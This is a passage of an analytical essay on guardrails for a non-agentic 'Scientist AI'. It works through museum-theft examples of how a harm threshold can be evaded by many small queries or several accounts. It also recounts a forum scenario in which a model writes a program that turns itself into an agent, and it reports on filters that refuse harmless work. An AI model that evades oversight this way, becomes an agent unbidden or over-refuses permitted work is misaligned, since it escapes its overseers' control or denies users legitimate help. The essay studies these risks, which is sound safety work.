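The head of security would lose more than the burglar from a ban on questions about agents. The burglar needs to know what works, which he can learn from consequence queries. The head of security also needs to know what thieves are likely to try, which is a question about agents.

Consequence queries would reveal that forcing the front door works 1% of the time, using the skylight 10% and hiding in a cupboard 90%. The burglar could choose the cupboard from these figures alone. But if the head of security had only these figures and assumed that thieves used each method equally often, she would conclude that the cupboard accounted for 89% of successful thefts and spend nearly her whole budget guarding against it. In fact, so few thieves hide there that each method accounts for a third of successful thefts.

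Economics would suffer too, since it is largely about what people do when prices and rules change. Suppose the museum raises its ticket price from €10 to €12. It will take in less money if more than one visitor in six stays away, so predicting the effect on its income depends entirely on forecasting the visitors' behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues list "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" among the questions the Scientist AI should answer, and the answer depends on what drivers and companies would do.

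A looser ban could allow questions about outcomes, such as ticket income or emissions, and refuse only those that ask directly what an agent would do. Many questions in economics would then still be allowed. But so would "if the side door stayed unlocked, how probable would a theft be?", and the burglar could again use the answers to score unfinished plans.

LawZero can't remove forecasts of agents from the system altogether, because the filter has to predict what the person asking will do with an answer to estimate the harm from it. Suppose 1,000 people, each concerned with a different museum, ask how thieves usually get in. Most work in security, and the answer helps them cut the chance of a theft from 1% to 0.5%. The rest are burglars, and the answer raises their chance of success from 10% to 40%.

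| Burglars among 1,000 people asking | Expected thefts if the system refuses | Expected thefts if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

Answering prevents more thefts than it enables as long as no more than 16 of the 1,000 people asking are burglars. Whether to answer therefore depends on a forecast about supposed agents, the people who might be asking. The ban can apply only to the public interface, so anyone who obtains the Predictor itself also gets its information about thieves.

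### What the guardrail measures

A filter based on harm avoids having to define a question about agents. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write the quantity that the guardrail checks as

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release the answer) − logit Q(H | c, withhold it),

where H is the harm, c is the context and logit stands for log-odds. The threshold for Δ is called α. "Release" and "withhold" are interventions, so the Predictor doesn't treat the release as evidence that the answer was safe.

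If an answer would raise the probability of a theft from 0.1% to 0.2%, Δ is about 0.69. Doubling any small probability gives nearly the same Δ, so the rule responds to relative changes in risk. With α at 1, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to five in a million, where Δ is 1.61, but release one that raised it from 10% to 20%, where Δ is 0.81, even though the second answer adds 25,000 times as much risk.

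To avoid infinite values, Bengio and colleagues replace every probability below some small ε with ε before taking logarithms, which also partly remedies this problem. If ε were one in 100,000, both tiny risks would count as one in 100,000, Δ would be zero, and the system would release the answer. The 10% case would need a lower α, which designers could set for more serious harms.

The rule also depends on silence being the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need a separate analysis. The head of security often faces such a risk, because without an answer the museum stays just as easy to rob.

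### Ten answers that each pass

Answers that each pass the guardrail can add up to a serious risk, as with the burglar's questions about the shift change and the cameras. Suppose α is 0.5 and he asks ten questions whose answers each add 0.4. If the increases accumulate, the risk again goes from 0.1% to about 5%.

The paper allows the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries, but this doesn't solve the problem because the rule measures only how much each answer adds to the existing risk. After nine answers, the risk is about 3.5%. Even if its estimate includes that risk, the guardrail still compares releasing the tenth answer with withholding it, and releases it because the increase is only 0.4 percentage points.

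A history does help when answers are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the location of the vault and the code to its door each leave the risk at 0.1%, but together they raise it to 10%. A guardrail without a history would release both, while one with a history would withhold the second answer because it raises the log-odds by about 4.7. The burglar could then use another account to ask for the code, so the history would have to cover every user.

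The paper calls its separate limit on the total increase A_safe. Bengio and colleagues say that someone must check or assume for each deployment that the guarded posterior stays within A_safe, and must also work out how the increases from single answers combine.

For a deployment of fixed length, they suggest dividing the limit among the answers or keeping a running budget. Both would be hard to use at a museum. Suppose A_safe is 2, which would let the risk rise from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If the system expects 1,000 relevant questions a year, an equal share is 0.002 per answer, and almost any useful answer about the building would exceed that. With a running budget, five answers that each add 0.4 would use up the whole budget, and the head of security might be refused because she asked sixth. Resetting the budget for each user would be fairer to her, but a burglar could then get all ten answers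 by using two accounts.

### Letting some people ask

It may be easier to change who asks than to judge each question, because the effect of answering depends so much on how many of the people asking are burglars. In the example with 1,000 people, answering makes things worse if 30 are burglars, but if checks on users reduced that number to one, answering would nearly halve the thefts. The Predictor can't make this check from the text alone, because a burglar can also write "I am the head of security".

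Anthropic already works this way with language models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Fable's safeguards depend on the subject and the task, not on whether a question mentions an agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they block high-risk cybersecurity work such as penetration testing. An older Claude model answers instead. In a penetration test, people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Walking the museum as a thief would and trying every handle is the same kind of test for a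 building, so this filter, too, stops some of the work that defenders most need.

Filtering also blocks harmless work. When the first version of Fable came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the model's cautious safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In early testing, version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If so, a large share of the earlier refusals probably protected nobody. A filter's refusal rate is a poor guide to how much it protects people.

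Vetting leaves many defenders out. In June, Anthropic had recently expanded its programme for cyber defenders from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry". Boehm welcomed the general release for that reason, but when the public version's safeguards caught a cybersecurity request, it was passed to a weaker model. The difference in capability can be substantial. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

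Anthropic also gives business customers outside the verification programme limited access to Mythos 5.2, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them. Because the product restricts what the model does for a customer, Anthropic relies less on knowing who the customer is. A similar arrangement would suit a small museum, which could get answers about thieves in a building after proving that the building is its own.

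LawZero could combine these methods by offering fact mode to the public and agent queries to people it has vetted. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to the Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation. But the guard who plans a theft works for the museum, and so might well pass the vetting. Vetting also does little about honest users who build an agent without noticing.

### Agents that nobody meant to build

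Critics of the Scientist AI argue on a forum that this second problem is common. They say an oracle becomes part of some kind of agent as soon as its answers regularly lead to actions, even if no observations flow back to it. It may therefore be hard to avoid building an agent.

Suppose the museum's staff ask the Predictor each evening which doors to lock first. Someone tires of copying the answers and connects it to the electronic locks. Later, a colleague adds the previous night's alarm log to the context to make the answers more accurate. The museum now has a system that observes, chooses and acts every night, although nobody decided to build one.

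The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes this much further. A user asks a language model that has no goals for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that asks the same model for ideas, has it write code for each idea, and runs the code. The user doesn't run the program, but in the essay's scenario it could have become a powerful agent if he had. The model doesn't need to want to become an agent, because a program that repeatedly calls a capable model is a good way to get things done.

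Neither of the user's two questions mentions an agent, so a ban on questions about agents would let both through. The Predictor returns only numbers, so it couldn't write the program, but the Explainer or a user could propose it, and an honest Predictor might then rate it as the best option. The essay's further claim, that a short program could lead to a system that improves itself and kills people, is much more speculative. The program would have to find computers to run on and keep working despite its own errors, and everyone who could stop it would have to fail.

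Defenders of oracles reply that even in an accidental agent of this kind, the oracle doesn't pick its answers for their effects. If the museum's staff disconnected the locks, the Predictor would not look for another way to keep the doors shut.

This is a good reason to fear the lock program less than an agent with hidden goals, but it doesn't make the program safe. Suppose the program runs only consequence queries, such as "if these doors stayed locked, how probable would a theft be?", and picks the arrangement with the lowest probability. It may well lock every door, including the fire exits. A cleaner working late then couldn't get out, even though no query mentioned a thief and every probability was correct.

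A check on the questions would find nothing wrong here, so the guardrail has to check each action, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. The designers would have to include trapped staff in their definition of harm and decide what the locks should do when the guardrail blocks a command. The 2026 paper calls for a conservative default action in such cases, because doing nothing may not be safe. If the fire exits are already locked when the guardrail blocks a command, the default should be to unlock them and call the guard.
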